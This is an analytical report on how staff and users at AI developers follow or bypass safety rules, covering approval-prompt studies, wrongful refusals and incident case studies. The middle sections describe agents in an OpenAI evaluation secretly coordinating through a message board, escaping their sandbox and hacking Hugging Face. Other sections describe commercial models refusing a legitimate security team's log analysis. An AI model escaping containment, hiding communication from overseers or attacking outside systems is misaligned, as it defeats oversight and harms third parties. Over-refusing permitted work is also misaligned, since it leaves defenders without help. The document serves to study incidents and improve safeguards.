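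About 77% of respondents said that they checked a request more carefully if it involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 82% were more willing to approve when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Half also set limits before the agent started, and 74% reviewed its changes by hand. These habits resemble shadow security, so a person who clicks through prompts may still care about safety. But a review at the end only helps if the harm can still be undone. The user can fix a badly written function before releasing it, but can't take back a password that the agent has already sent to a stranger.

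Some of the interviewees' reasons fit the flawed-rule explanation and others fit production pressure. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Another said that with three hours left to deliver, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a settled preference. A tool that treated approvals given under a deadline as a standing instruction would keep approving everything after the deadline had passed.

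*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) draws on 290 public reports of coding agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not give them enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). Prompts usually show a command but not its effect. An ordinary-looking command may run a script whose contents the user never sees, so even a perfectly disciplined user would approve it.

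Dekker's objection to accident studies applies here, so we can't use these numbers to judge how dangerous it is to turn prompts off. Users had allowed everything in about 28% of the reports, but a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start without prompts anyway. The comparison is only rough because the reports cover 13 products over two years. User review was a factor in 105 reports, compared with 168 for the AI model's own errors and 218 for flaws in the software around the model.

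Zhong and colleagues built an alternative whose results support the flawed-rule explanation. Their file system holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen them together, and interrupts the work only to ask about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the usual method, but users had to respond to fewer requests. If people can keep the protection with fewer interruptions, the original number of prompts was not necessary for safety.

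Other evidence suggests that people can review an agent's actions fairly well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven, over four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands. They also distinguished mild cases from serious ones. Most (88%) let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

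The two studies measured different things, as one involved unrequested phone calls and the other dangerous commands. But Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and participants saw at most 18 of them. This suggests that obscure prompts and long sessions partly explain the low figure for Anthropic's testers, and that the figure is not a fixed limit on human attention.

In a second group, an AI model handled the routine actions and passed the rest to the participant, who saw ten prompts. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, so cutting the prompts from eighteen to ten brought no visible improvement. However, eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The model also passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so the study did not test what an automated check would block by itself.

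A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, publishing, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, this group blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions, less than either of the other groups. People who set their own rules may feel protected and read the prompts less critically, although the study cannot confirm that. It does show that a developer can't solve the problem just by giving users more control.

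### When a safeguard blocks honest work

Approval prompts slow users down, but users can always click through them. A refusal may leave an honest user unable to do the work with that product. A refusal is wrongful when a safeguard blocks a request that its developer would have allowed if the developer had known who was asking and why.

Hugging Face met this problem in July 2026 while defending itself against intruders that later turned out to be OpenAI's models. Its security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted AI models to reconstruct what the intruder had done. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. It finished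 the analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the models that had "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

The safeguards responded to text that did contain attack material, and they had no way to identify the sender as a defender. They had not malfunctioned, but the rule was badly suited to one kind of legitimate task. The workaround was unusually responsible, since a security team chose it, kept sensitive data in-house and published an account of it. The developer whose models refused would have learned much less from its own records, which would show a series of blocked requests for hacking material and then no further requests, just as they would if the safeguards had stopped an attacker.

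Some commentators used the case to argue for weaker safeguards. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, as saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that the restrictions could drive customers towards Chinese rivals. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders can't rely on tools that may refuse to examine malicious code during an attack.

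Sacks has a point when a freely available model does a task equally well, because attackers can download that model, so a refusal inconveniences the defender and barely hinders them. His point is weaker for tasks that only the strongest commercial models can do. We also can't infer from one blocked defender how many attackers the same safeguards stopped, since those attacks never made the news. Delangue's company is built around open models, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Hugging Face was more restrained in its own report, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

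The developers were also under pressure to be strict. Forlini reports that in June, a month before the attack, the American government used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two models after officials heard of a way around one model's cyber safeguards. A developer that fears such a penalty will tend to accept more wrongful refusals.

### How common wrongful refusals are

*Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, from the newsletter The Batch, mentions that the writer's team recently had an experience with commercial models similar to Hugging Face's. These two accounts show that honest users run into such refusals, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

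Claude Code's automated check provides a rate for one safeguard. When Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work in March, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. That sounds negligible, but dangerous actions are rare too. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the check catches 83% of those, as it did with the 52 real cases. In 100,000 actions:

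- 100 are dangerous, and the check blocks 83 of them;
- 99,900 are harmless, and the check blocks about 400 of them.

More than four out of five blocks would then be mistaken. A count of blocked actions is therefore a poor measure of how much harm a safeguard has prevented. Anthropic mentions that at Gusto, a customer that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a blocked action, and calls this evidence that the check does "real work". That may well be right, but if each session contained 25 harmless actions, an error rate of 0.4% would also produce at least one block in about 10% of sessions (1 − 0.996²⁵). Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

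The harm a wrongful refusal does matters as much as its frequency. In Claude Code the agent usually finds another way to proceed, so the user may lose only a few seconds, but a security team that loses its analysis tool during an attack may suffer much greater harm. Repeated wrongful blocks can also lead users to turn off the protection. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not suit the work, for instance because it blocked a project's own tests. The program would then offer to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough such offers some users switched the sandbox off altogether. In another report, a user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user made a bad choice, but a setting that allowed the agent to delete only duplicates would have made that choice unnecessary.

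### Trusted-access programmes

A developer can reduce wrongful refusals without loosening its safeguards for everyone by identifying honest users in advance. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. Members who pass stricter checks get more capable tools. OpenAI says its safeguards block vetted defenders' authorised security work less often, but members must still follow its usage policies, which forbid data theft and unauthorised destructive testing. Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model more tightly, giving access to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*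 (2026).

Membership is a waiver that replaces a workaround the developer can't see with an exception it has approved and can monitor. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). That will help next time if Hugging Face uses OpenAI's models, but it would not have prevented the refusals by Anthropic's models that led the team to use GLM-5.2. The attack also spread over a weekend, when it would have been hard to start verifying the team's identity. A defender would therefore need a waiver from every provider whose models it might use, before an emergency begins.

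Vetting has drawbacks however many organisations a developer admits. A developer that admits few leaves out small companies that also come under attack, and they will keep using workarounds. Admitting thousands means relying more on automated checks, and makes a dishonest member or a stolen account more likely. Trusted access also does little for the nurse who asks a chatbot about a lethal dose, because she will not apply for special status to ask one question.

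### Unapproved AI tools at work

Hugging Face switched models openly, but employees can do the same without telling their employer. If their employer's approved AI tool refuses a task or does it badly, they can open another one in a browser. This can be a form of shadow security, but it may remove protections that the employee doesn't know about. Hugging Face ran the substitute model on its own machines, whereas an employee who pasted the same log into an unapproved public chatbot would have sent the company's credentials to an outside firm.

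Some practitioners set their own limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and one interviewee was more comfortable with models hosted on the company's own systems. These are statements of intent about coding agents in general, so they don't show what people do with a tool their employer has banned.

When employees take a task to another tool, the approved tool's records will not show it. Recorded refusals might even fall because people with difficult requests have stopped using the approved tool, and a manager could mistake the drop for evidence that the safeguard fits better. Asking employees which task they took elsewhere would be more useful. If several of them name the same legitimate task that the approved tool refuses, the restriction probably needs to change. If the approved tool would have done the task and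 they just preferred another, that is closer to Reason's optimising violation, and the employer has less cause to change the rule.

### Why honest and malicious workarounds need separate counts

All these inferences depend on knowing that the users were honest. If a developer pools their workarounds with attackers' attempts, as it might with the nurse's question and the would-be poisoner's, it will misread the figures, because the two groups respond differently to a refusal. Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 people in a month, of whom 900 are honest and 100 are malicious. Most of the honest people give up or use another product, and only 10% try again with different wording. Attackers are more persistent, and 90% of them try again. The developer then sees 90 retries from each group, so attackers make up half of the people who retry even though they were only a tenth of those blocked.

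If the developer studied only the retries, it would conclude that half of those who struggled with the filter were attackers, and might tighten the filter. The 810 honest people who gave up would not appear in its data. A survey of everyone the filter had blocked would show that 90% were honest, and the developer might then loosen the filter, which would also help the 100 attackers. The developer can't decide what to do from either proportion alone, because one successful attack may do more harm than hundreds of wrongful refusals.

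Trusted-access programmes can also help count wrongful refusals. The developer has already checked members' identities and work, so it can treat most refusals they receive as wrongful and review them individually. Members are specialists, so their refusal rate won't match the general public's, but the refusals can show which legitimate security tasks the filter obstructs. For unvetted users, the developer would have to have people judge a random sample of refusals in context, including those after which the user never came back.

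## What do deviations inside AI companies reveal?

Developers can count how often users click through a prompt, but no published study appears to measure how often staff at an AI company follow its safety rules, the way Koppel and colleagues did for nurses. The public evidence consists of incident reports, leaks to journalists and the companies' own disclosures.

This evidence over-represents failures. An incident report covers the weeks before something went wrong, people who talk to journalists are often unhappy with their employer, and companies choose most of what they disclose. Dekker's objection to accident studies therefore applies to all of it. The cases can show how a deviation came about, and sometimes which explanation fits it better, but not how common such deviations are.

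### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case is how people at OpenAI handled the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI gives the dates in a technical report on the incident, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the findings. The models worked as agents, many at a time, in a research environment that OpenAI had designed to keep most of them apart from one another and, for many tasks, off the internet. They found a way to leave each other messages, which OpenAI calls a message board, and a way to get online. Staff noticed parts of this several times:

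| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using the message board | They advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After a shared service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, closed the weaknesses they knew of and rebuilt it |
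| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity involving internal credentials | They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

Agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI connected its own models to it.

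In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI published two documents on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but the summary says that they "should have". Unlike "could", which means only that an earlier response was possible, "should" implies that people fell short of a standard, but neither document identifies the standard.

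It is therefore unclear whether anyone broke a rule on 27 June. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If the old rules left those decisions to the on-call staff, the staff made a poor judgment that the rules allowed, and the main fault lies in the gaps in the rules. If a rule required them to stop the run or call in another team, their advice was a deviation. An investigator could settle this by reading the instructions that on-call staff had that day.

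The sequence resembles the one Vaughan found at NASA. Staff saw something the design did not allow, examined it, repaired part of it and carried on. But people have to see a problem repeatedly before they get used to it, and at OpenAI the knowledge was split between different groups. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 and 6 July were not aware of the message board or of what the agents' communication meant. On-call staff had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May. This looks more like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy than like declining discipline. It would matter a great deal whether the June responders recorded their findings where the July responders would look.

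Normalization may still explain what individual groups did. The team that saw forbidden internet access in May had perhaps watched agents misbehave so often that another case did not seem urgent. The on-call staff in June had a different problem. The evaluation asked agents to hack, so the staff would expect suspicious activity and may have mistaken a real escape for part of the exercise.

Staff were able to stop the run, since they did so on 19 July. But OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt evaluations quickly, which suggests that stopping them had been awkward. A responder who has to track down each run by hand has an extra reason to conclude that stopping is unnecessary.

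Whether the June advice was reasonable also depends on how often such alerts are harmless. Suppose that stopping an evaluation delays a developer's work by one day, while a breach forces it to suspend work for 60 days. Stopping then saves time on average if the chance of a breach is above 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. Counting harm to other companies would lower that threshold. At 1 in 60, responders would stop 59 evaluations needlessly for every breach they prevented, and after a year of this they might well think the rule was useless.

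We would therefore need to know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had handled and how those had ended. If the June alert was the first of its kind, letting the evaluation continue is hard to defend. If 300 earlier alerts had been harmless, the advice would have seemed sensible at the time. It could still have been wrong, because harmless alerts from weaker models are poor evidence about a stronger one.

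Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of how its staff made these decisions. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents in training, and they did not verify OpenAI's report. We therefore know in detail why many of the agents joined the attack, but very little about why the staff let the evaluation run. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report doesn't include its employees' reasoning either. A single note from 27 June explaining the advice would do more to distinguish between the two explanations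 than any further detail about the agents. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents before it began its own.

The agents' rule-breaking resembled that of people who face infeasible rules. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

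### Employees who asked for more monitoring

Some employees had noticed the lack of monitoring months before the breach. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times story, reports that two of them emailed top executives because they were worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, OpenAI added no further security measures.

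The employees seem to have been right about the weak point, since monitoring evidently could have helped. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and the employees may have had other measures in mind.

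This is the clearest sign of production pressure in the case, because the executives gave the release date as their reason. However, nobody in the exchange skipped a required check. Two employees said in effect that a safeguard covered too little, and the people who could have extended it chose not to. For the staff, this fits the flawed-rule explanation, and they reported the flaw openly instead of working around it. The explanation that discipline declined could apply only to the executives, and only if they had once been more willing to delay a test for safety.

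The exchange also doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. No published evidence shows that the on-call staff were thinking about a release date, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and journalists mostly hear about the ones that came true. This refusal would look like an isolated misjudgment if OpenAI's executives had agreed to eight of the last ten requests for more monitoring, but like a policy if they had turned down all ten because of the schedule. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, reports that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but accepted that it needs to improve faster. A count of the concerns raised through those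 channels, with what managers did about each, would show how seriously the company takes them.

Other employees describe weak security much earlier. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, cites five people who say that staff raised concerns before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

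One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights.

If the five people are right, "declining discipline" is a poor description, because security had never been strict. An engineer who browsed another team's code may have broken no rule. The danger still grew, because AI agents can now search through a repository whose density and complexity may once have deterred thieves. A practice that was tolerable in 2022 could therefore have become dangerous by 2026 without anyone behaving differently. A record of deviations would not have shown this, because the problem was a permissive rule that people followed.

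The five sources are anonymous, and people whose advice was rejected may remember the past as worse than it was. Security audits from 2022 onwards would be better evidence of whether controls loosened or were always loose. OpenAI seems to have accepted part of the criticism. One source told Reuters that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure.

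### When an exception becomes the real rule

OpenAI ran the July evaluations without many of the safeguards on its public products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. Those products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, so results with the filters on would have partly reflected the filters rather than the models' abilities. Gioino reported that Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. Sabin adds that Meta has disclosed a similar breach, though that alone doesn't show that Meta had turned off any safeguards.

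If a developer plans a test without safeguards and someone with the authority to do so approves running it that way, the test is an approved exception, not a deviation. Counting it as a deviation would make the staff who ran it look undisciplined for doing what their employer wanted.

But approved exceptions differ in how much control they leave. In the invented example, the head of security waived the rule for one restart and required somebody to watch the network traffic overnight. OpenAI's exception was much broader. According to its report, research work, including training and evaluation, often does not include the safeguards on its public products. An exception that covers a whole class of work, has no end date and needs no fresh decision is in practice the rule. The safeguards on ChatGPT would therefore have revealed little about how OpenAI protected its research models.

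In practice, the rule was that the sandbox had to contain the models. That can be a sensible rule, but it makes the exception safe only while the sandbox works. By late May, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, and they had further warnings on 27 June and 5 July. Each warning was a reason to suspend the exception until somebody had shown that the sandbox would contain the models. Instead, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing with the same safeguards off. Perhaps nobody had written down that the exception depended on the sandbox, in which case responders would have had no reason to connect the warnings to the exception.

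The exception was also broader than its purpose required. A filter that blocks hacking requests would spoil a test of hacking, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff would interfere much less. OpenAI was already using such monitors on many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

The instructions that OpenAI gives its public models are a harder case. In early experiments after the incident, those instructions and the software around the public models made attacks on outside systems more than 100 times less likely. An attack rate of 5% of test runs, for example, would fall below 1 in 2,000. But a model told to stay within bounds may also try fewer ideas, which would lead the developer to underestimate what it could do without those instructions. Developers therefore have to weigh each safeguard separately.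 The purpose of the test justifies switching one off only if leaving it on would distort the result.

We can't tell from the public record whether this exception was badly designed or gradually expanded. If OpenAI's first tests without safeguards each had a named approver and a written condition about the sandbox, and later teams just copied the earlier set-up, then discipline declined, even if every team believed it had permission. If nobody ever set a condition, the rule was flawed from the start. Comparing the approvals for the first few tests with those for the July tests would show which happened. Even a complete set of signatures would not prove that the exception was safe, since a NASA manager formally waived the 1985 launch constraint before each of that year's remaining flights.

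Two developers made similar exceptions, which suggests that the cause lies in the work itself rather than in one careless team. Anyone who measures dangerous abilities has a reason to remove whatever hides them. But the similarity does not show that the exceptions were sound, because whole industries can come to accept a bad practice, as airlines did with unstable approaches.

### Prompt changes at xAI

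By May 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, required staff to have changes to the system prompt for its chatbot, Grok, reviewed before they took effect. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that shapes how Grok answers users.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and that its review process for such changes "was circumvented". It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review and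 set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

xAI thus presented the May change as one person's violation of a sound rule. That may be right, but a company has an interest in blaming an individual, and xAI did not publish the person's reasons. The time of day is ambiguous. Someone who wanted to avoid colleagues might choose 3:15 in the morning, but so might an engineer who was trying to fix an urgent problem and had no reviewer awake to ask.

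Two changes three months apart are not enough to establish a routine violation. We would need to know how many times staff changed the prompt over those months and how often they skipped the review. If they skipped it for two changes out of 200, xAI had two isolated violations. If they skipped it for 60, avoiding review was common and users had noticed only the two most embarrassing cases. An investigator would then have to ask how long a review took. A team that adjusts a prompt several times a day cannot wait two days for each approval, so a rule that required this would be flawed.

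The case does reveal a weakness in xAI's system. Software can block a change until a second person approves it, but in May the system still let somebody bypass that approval, even though an employee had made an unapproved change in February. The promised technical check would have been useful whether the person who made the May change was malicious, hurried or overconfident.

### Rules that Anthropic changed after missing them

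Anthropic reported four shortfalls in its 2024 review of its Responsible Scaling Policy without an accident forcing it to, which makes the review a different kind of evidence. A developer that reports four shortfalls can look less disciplined than one that reports none, but it may only have checked more carefully. Readers would need to know how many requirements Anthropic checked to judge whether four is a lot.

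The evaluation was three days late. That delay alone could not justify doubling the three-month interval between evaluations, but Anthropic also said that its teams should not have to rush.

Later rounds could test that reason, because teams then had six months instead of three. If they spent four or five months on careful work, three months was too short and the rule was flawed. If they did little until the fifth month and then rushed as before, the longer interval only postponed the problem. A record of how the evaluators spent their time in each round would show which happened. Whether they met the new deadline would reveal much less, because six months is far easier to meet than three.

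Anthropic changed or clarified its text for three of the four shortfalls, which isn't suspicious in itself. The first version of any rule is likely to contain mistakes, and staff often find them by failing to comply. Anthropic kept the standard for the other one. That shortfall was arguably the most important for safety, because an evaluation that uses weak techniques can make a dangerous model look harmless.

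The weakness is that Anthropic itself decided whether its rules should change. A company that has missed a deadline benefits from concluding that the deadline was wrong, even if everyone involved is sincere. An outside reviewer could have recommended keeping or changing each rule before seeing what Anthropic preferred. If the reviewer and Anthropic had agreed on all four rules, we could be more confident that the changes reflected what Anthropic had learned.

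Frequent revisions make such judgments harder. Five versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between February and July 2026, on average less than five weeks apart. A duty due every three to six months may not come up before the text around it changes. Staff then have too few occasions to follow or break a given version for anyone to say whether they usually follow it.

After July, OpenAI tightened its rules by making monitoring compulsory for the kind of evaluation that had gone wrong. The change followed new safety information, as Barkett and colleagues would expect of a company that is learning. But OpenAI also made the change during a public scandal, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company that same month. A better test will be whether OpenAI keeps the rule once attention has faded and the extra computing starts to delay a release.

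## How could an AI developer record deviations and learn from them?

OpenAI can find out whether its staff keep following the new monitoring rule only if it starts counting deviations before the next incident. Any developer that wants to know this needs a deviation log that records each time staff did not follow a rule and how often the rule applied. It also needs people to find out why staff deviated, choose a remedy and later check whether it worked.

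Parts of such a system exist. AI companies log a lot automatically and take reports from staff, and OpenAI has published rules for pausing runs and disclosing incidents. Airlines observe ordinary flights, and drug manufacturers have to investigate their deviations. Combining them at an AI developer is still only a proposal. A developer that tried it should start with perhaps ten important rules, because logging takes effort and uses up some of the staff's compliance budget.

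### What to record

In the invented example of the sandbox check, the software that launches training runs could record whether the check took place before each restart, which version of the rule applied, whether the checking tool was working and whether anyone overrode it. It would also have to record restarts that followed the rule, so that the developer could calculate how often staff deviated from it. Nurses who had to explain every barcode override mostly gave the same stock reason, so a developer would learn more by recording facts automatically and interviewing people about a sample of cases than by asking staff to type an explanation each time.

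Investigators also need to know what the AI system did. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend that developers keep agents' activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools that agents use. They borrow from aviation, where one common scheme traces accidents from unsafe acts through supervision to the organisation's decisions. But their categories of causes for AI incidents mostly concern the agent: how its developer built it, the conditions it worked in and its mistakes in reasoning. A developer should also record what its staff decided when an alert came in. Staff should write a sentence giving their reason before anyone knows the outcome, so that hindsight can't change it.

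Waivers belong in a separate register. Each entry would list the rule, the person who approved the waiver, the protection that replaces the skipped step, and an expiry date. It would also state what the waiver depends on, such as a working sandbox, so that staff know when to suspend it. The register should also show how many times each waiver has been renewed, because an exception can become routine, as NASA's launch-constraint waivers did. After a third renewal, the developer could require someone outside the team to decide whether to change the rule or end the exception.

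In a walk-through, the author of a rule and someone who does the job go step by step through the last time the rule applied. The author asks what each step is for, when the person would skip it and what they would do instead. This takes little effort and can reveal steps that nobody understands. But people may describe what they ought to do rather than what they actually do, so the author should compare their answers with the log.

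Staff reports can cover dangers that no rule mentions. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to all personnel, covers the safety of the company's technology and allows anonymous reports. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, the policy treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Its examples include violations of the Preparedness Framework and gaps in red-teaming, so staff can report flawed rules as well as violations. OpenAI commits to acknowledging a report within two business days and providing an update within 30 days. However, a prompt reply may not fix the problem. Executives did answer the two employees who asked for more monitoring. A useful record would also show who decided on each report, what changed and, if nothing did, why not.

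| Source of data | What to count it against | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic records | Every occasion on which the rule applied | Anthropic counts users' responses to approval prompts; proposed here for staff |
| Waiver register | Occasions on which the rule applied, and requests refused | Proposed |
| Observation of normal work | Steps observed | Airlines; proposed for AI developers |
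| Walk-throughs | Steps discussed | Safety research; proposed as a routine |
| Staff reports | No reliable total | OpenAI and other companies |

The number of staff reports doesn't reliably show how many problems there are, because nobody knows how many problems staff noticed but didn't report. If reports double, there may be twice as many problems, or staff may have started to trust the people who read the reports.

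### Why a count needs the number of occasions

A developer that doesn't record how often a rule applied can mistake an improvement for a decline. Suppose a monitoring rule covers 100 runs a month and teams break it in 5% of them, or five runs. The developer then extends the rule to 1,000 runs a month, much as OpenAI widened its monitoring after July, and teams break it in 2% of them, or 20 runs. Compliance has improved, but a manager who looked only at the total would see four times as many deviations.

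The developer also has to decide what counts as an occasion for following the rule. If a rule requires a check before each restart, the developer should count restarts, not projects. Otherwise, a project that skips the check on one of its 50 restarts would look as bad as a project that skips it on its only restart. The count should start again from zero when a new version of the rule takes effect, because staff are then following or breaking a different rule.

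### Observing normal work

Automatic records contain only what their designers thought to include. Airlines gathered information that these records miss through the Line Operations Safety Audit, which the psychologist Robert Helmreich and his colleagues at the University of Texas developed with US airlines in the 1990s. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, published a manual for the audit in 2002.

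The observers in these cockpit audits of ordinary flights are usually trained pilots, and a crew can refuse an observer. The observer notes the crew's errors and any threats the crew did not cause, such as bad weather or a confusing instruction from air traffic control, and how the crew dealt with both. The forms contain no names, and the airline cannot use them to discipline anyone. Afterwards, representatives of the airline and its pilots go through the data together and remove any recorded error that the airline's procedures allow. The airline then picks a few problems to work on, tells its pilots the results and repeats the audit some years later.

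The early audits showed that the most frequent deviations are not necessarily the most harmful. In a 2000 article in the medical journal *BMJ*, Helmreich reported that more than half of the recorded errors were deliberate violations, but only about 2% of these had consequences, such as putting the aircraft in an unsafe position. Errors from a lack of skill made up only about 5% of the total, but roughly two-thirds of them had consequences. So out of every 100 errors, about one was a violation with consequences, and three or four were skill errors with consequences. An airline that ranked problems by frequency would have chosen the wrong priority. But the 2% figure can't show that the violations were safe, because some procedures guard against events too rare to appear in an audit of ordinary flights.

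Continental Airlines ran an audit in 1996 and then trained its pilots to expect errors and catch them. In a second audit in 2000, it found about 70% fewer approaches that failed to meet its criteria for a stable landing. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison airline, and other things may have changed in those four years.

Crews may also fly more carefully with an observer behind them. The US Air Force crews still broke procedures on purpose while observers watched, but they may have done so more often when unobserved. An AI developer that also had automatic records could estimate this effect by comparing restarts with and without an observer. If teams skipped the sandbox check in 2% of restarts with an observer present and in 15% of the others, observation would be a poor guide to how often people skip the check, though it could still show how they do the work.

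An observer at an AI developer could be present when safety rules apply, such as during a restart, the handover of an alert between shifts or the meeting that approves a release. She would learn little from sitting beside an engineer all day, because much of the work happens silently on a screen. She should come from another team, so that she understands the work but has no stake in the schedule.

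### Investigating deviations as drug manufacturers do

Drug manufacturers have to consider how a deviation affected the product, as well as what the worker did. American regulations require them to record and justify any deviation from written production procedures. They must also investigate any batch that fails its specification or shows an unexplained discrepancy, even if it has already been shipped, and extend the investigation to other batches that may have the same problem.

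An AI developer that discovered a skipped sandbox check could do the same. Staff would test the sandbox and search that run's network traffic for signs of a leak before asking who skipped the check. They would then find the other runs that used the same set-up, including those whose teams did the check, because the check could have missed a fault that affects them too.

European guidelines for drug manufacturing also require a company that blames human error to justify that conclusion and show that it has not overlooked a problem in the process, the procedure or the system. This makes it harder to write "operator error" on a form and send the operator for retraining when the rule itself may be flawed.

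The manufacturer then corrects the fault, takes steps to prevent a repeat and later checks whether those steps worked. For example, if it retrained its staff, it would still have to check whether the deviation came back after everyone had attended the course.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a similar sequence for a model's misbehaviour. The company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its existing evaluations had not captured and paused access. It used those failures to build new evaluations, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. A developer could handle deviations by its own staff in the same way.

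The comparison has limits. A drug company makes the same product for years, so it can compare this month's batches with last year's. An AI developer may have replaced both the model and the training method before it can tell whether a correction worked. It therefore needs to check sooner and accept less certainty.

### Choosing a remedy

Once a developer has diagnosed a deviation, it can change the rule, change the conditions of work or insist on compliance. Each remedy implies a prediction, which the developer can write down beforehand and check afterwards.

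| Diagnosis | Remedy | What should follow if the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| The rule does not fit the task | Rewrite it | Deviations fall, and the new version still catches faults |
| The rule is sound, but staff lack the time or a working tool | Supply what is missing | Deviations fall wherever the time or tool is available |
| The rule fits most work but not a few definable cases | Create an approved exception with an expiry date | Requests for waivers fall, and nobody uses the exception elsewhere |
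| The rule is sound and staff could follow it but do not | Enforce it | Deviations fall and stay low after managers stop watching |
| Another safeguard already covers the danger | Abolish it | The other safeguard catches the faults that the old check would have caught |

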